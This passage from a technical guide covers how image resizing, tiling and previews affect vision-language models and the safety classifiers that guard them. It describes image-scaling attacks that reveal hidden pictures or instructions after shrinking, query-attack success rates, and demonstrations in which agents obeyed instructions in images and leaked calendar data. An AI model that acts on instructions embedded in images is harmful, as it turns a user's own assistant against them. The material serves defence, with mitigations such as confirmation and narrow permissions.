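The 2020 tests support using area averaging, while Cakiroglu and colleagues showed in 2026 that it can erase the detail that decides an answer. Both results are correct because area averaging preserves only the mean brightness of each block of pixels. An attacker who wants a chosen picture to appear after shrinking has to change those means, which requires visible changes across much of the original. But area averaging can erase a detail even while preserving the means.

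Choosing an irregular scaling ratio doesn't solve this either. It can prevent exact losses with bicubic scaling, but exact losses were still possible with area averaging at a ratio of 3.01. They can't occur when the model receives the image at its original size, so the remedy is to keep more pixels.

### Size limits and refusal

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking images. A limit also keeps the scale ratio low. If a classifier takes 896-pixel images, limiting uploads to 1,792 pixels keeps the ratio at or below 2, where even a fixed bilinear filter can cover every pixel.

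For photographs of faces, Gao and colleagues' attack with 10,000 queries succeeded on 11% of images against the classifier alone, 60% at a ratio of 3 and 90% at a ratio of 5.

A strict limit would reject nearly every phone photo, so a consumer app needs to shrink photos on the phone before uploading them. The user can then check the smaller picture before sending it.

A vendor's image size limits are useful for catching mistakes. A developer can mark an image in a request to Claude so that the API returns an error instead of shrinking it. For example, a model on the standard tier rejects a marked screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, and the error message gives the largest size that fits. A high-resolution model accepts the same screenshot. If a request names several models, the image has to fit the limits of all of them. This setting would reveal a change of model or image source that would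 otherwise cause the API to shrink images without warning.

The setting has limits:

- It doesn't stop padding, format conversion or orientation correction.
- It doesn't cover the pages of a PDF, which Anthropic's software turns into images at a size the developer can't control.
- It applies only to images that the developer has marked, because shrinking is the default.

Anthropic's token-counting service applies the same check before the model runs, but only to images included in the request itself.

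OpenAI's guide describes no separate setting for rejecting oversized images, but the "original" detail level does much the same thing on gpt-6-astra and the GPT-5.6 family, where the API rejects images that need too many patches. On gpt-5.5, "original" shrinks large images without an error, so the application has to check their size itself.

Keeping images at full size is expensive. A phone photo of 4,032 by 3,024 pixels needs 126 × 95 = 11,970 patches, for which OpenAI bills 14,364 tokens. At the "high" setting, the same photo would use at most 3,000 tokens.

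More pixels can also cause new errors. Schild and de Melo enlarged images by 1.5 to 6 times, which added no detail and should have left the answers unchanged. On average, Pixtral-12B kept 89% of its originally correct answers, but Qwen3-VL-8B kept only 68%. A team should therefore test whether a larger standard image improves its own model's results before adopting it.

### Tiles as well as the whole picture

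A classifier with a small input can check a larger standard image in pieces. A 1,792 × 1,792 pixel image divides into exactly four 896 × 896 tiles, so a Gemma-based classifier can receive all of the image's detail.

Cutting the picture into tiles can split a word or an object between them. With nine overlapping tiles, any word or object up to 448 pixels wide and high fits completely inside at least one tile. The classifier also needs the whole picture, since a tile may lack the context that makes a scene harmful or harmless.

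Running the classifier ten times takes about ten times as much compute as running it once, and it raises more false alarms. If each run wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary images, and the errors were independent, 9.6% of ordinary images would be flagged at least once. Errors on overlapping tiles will often coincide, so the real figure should be lower. The team should set the blocking threshold based on the false-positive rate per upload, measured across all ten runs.

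Checking the whole picture is safer than checking just one crop, though it costs more. On 1,280 ordinary test items, Cakiroglu and colleagues found that re-examining a fixed central crop lowered a VLM's average score by 2.1 percentage points. Choosing the best of ten crops for each item raised it by 3.5 points, but that choice relied on knowing the correct answers, which a real system doesn't have.

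Tiles can still lose details if the software shrinks them. Cakiroglu and colleagues showed this with their pairs for VisualPRM, although they had to change pixel values more than twice as much as for a single resize. Cutting tiles from the standard image without shrinking them avoids the problem.

The same set of images can include blurred or much smaller copies to catch pictures that are readable only from a distance. These copies add classifier runs and false alarms, so they are easier to justify for a public image platform than for an assistant whose images only one user sees.

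### Showing people the model's view

Trail of Bits recommends showing users the picture the model receives whenever software has changed the original, even in command-line and API tools. The preview has to come from that exact picture, because a thumbnail the browser makes from the original can look different.

If a hosted model's resizing filter is undocumented, the application can't reproduce the vendor's resize exactly. But the vendor has no reason to resize a standard image that is already within its limits, so the application can show the user that image as is. A phone screen will shrink a large preview again, so the user needs a way to view it at full size.

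A preview helps people notice a substituted picture, a missing edge or a sideways photo. It won't help much with faint text, and it can't reveal an adversarial example that looks normal at every size. It also works only if someone looks at it, so an agent that opens hundreds of images without supervision needs other protection.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Giving every component the same image removes one way of hiding an instruction, but an agent can still mistake the instruction for its user's request. In the Ghostcommit demonstration, the agent obeyed an instruction that everyone could read.

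Trail of Bits therefore considers secure design of the whole system a stronger defence than any change to image processing. It recommends requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

A useful confirmation request shows the exact action, such as the recipient and contents of an email, because a request to "use the mail tool" gives the user little to judge. Frequent requests interrupt the work, and people learn to approve them without reading, so it makes sense to reserve requests for actions that are hard to undo or that send data to someone else.

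Narrow permissions work even when the user isn't paying attention. An assistant that answers questions about photographs doesn't need access to a calendar, and one that reads a calendar may not need to send email. Removing either permission would have prevented the data theft in Trail of Bits' main demonstration, whatever the model had read. Narrow permissions are less convenient, because the user has to do some tasks by hand or grant access when needed.

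Official guidance on images takes the same approach. The 2025 edition of OWASP's list, which the foundation replaced in August 2026, warns that attackers can hide instructions in images alongside harmless text. Its recommendations include giving an application only the access it needs and requiring human approval for high-risk actions. David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also emphasises ordinary software safeguards that limit what a system can do, because filters can't reliably keep malicious instructions away from a model. This guidance treats images as carriers of prompt injection. Official advice on resampling filters, or on giving a classifier and the model it guards the same picture, is hard to find.

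### Which repair fits which mismatch

The table lists the first repair to try for each problem and what that repair leaves unsolved. Any of these repairs can alter a classifier's results, so the team should repeat its tests afterwards.

| Problem | First repair | Further help | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different picture appears after shrinking | Standard image, resized once by area averaging | Upload size limit, preview | Adversarial examples |
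| Small text or objects disappear | Larger standard image, with tiles for the classifier | Refusal instead of silent shrinking | Detail too small for the standard image |
| Programs treat transparency differently | Blend with one background before the check | Preview | Lettering that matches the background |
| Colours or brightness differ | Convert to sRGB once | Preview | Loss of HDR highlights |
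| A photo is sideways in some views | Apply the rotation tag once | Software that detects orientation | Photos with wrong or missing tags |
| Some viewers receive extra frames | Keep one frame for everyone | Check every frame if users need the animation | More classifier runs for animations |
| Decoders produce different pictures | Decode once and save a new file | Compare digests | Small differences between JPEG decoders, if the new file is a JPEG |
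| A preview is cropped or out of date | Make previews from the standard image | Show reviewers the whole picture | Detail too small for the preview |
| Hashes of the same image differ | Hash the standard image | Rebuild the comparison list from similar copies | Lists that the operator can't rebuild |
| An agent clicks in the wrong place | Resize screenshots in the application and convert the positions | Zoom | The model's own errors in locating objects |
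| Text is too faint for people to notice | Read contrast-stretched copies | Confirmation and narrow permissions | Text below the detection limit |
| Pixel values contain hidden data | Resize or recompress before release | Check the output of decoding tools | Hidden data designed to survive compression |
| A message is readable only from a distance | Add blurred and reduced copies to the classifier's input | Train the classifier on such pictures | Unfamiliar styles and more false alarms |
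| An image contains adversarial changes | Narrow permissions | Area averaging, which removes the extra help from a weak resize | The model's own weakness |
| An agent obeys text that everyone can read | Confirmation and narrow permissions | Training and classifiers for prompt injection | Actions that users approve without reading |
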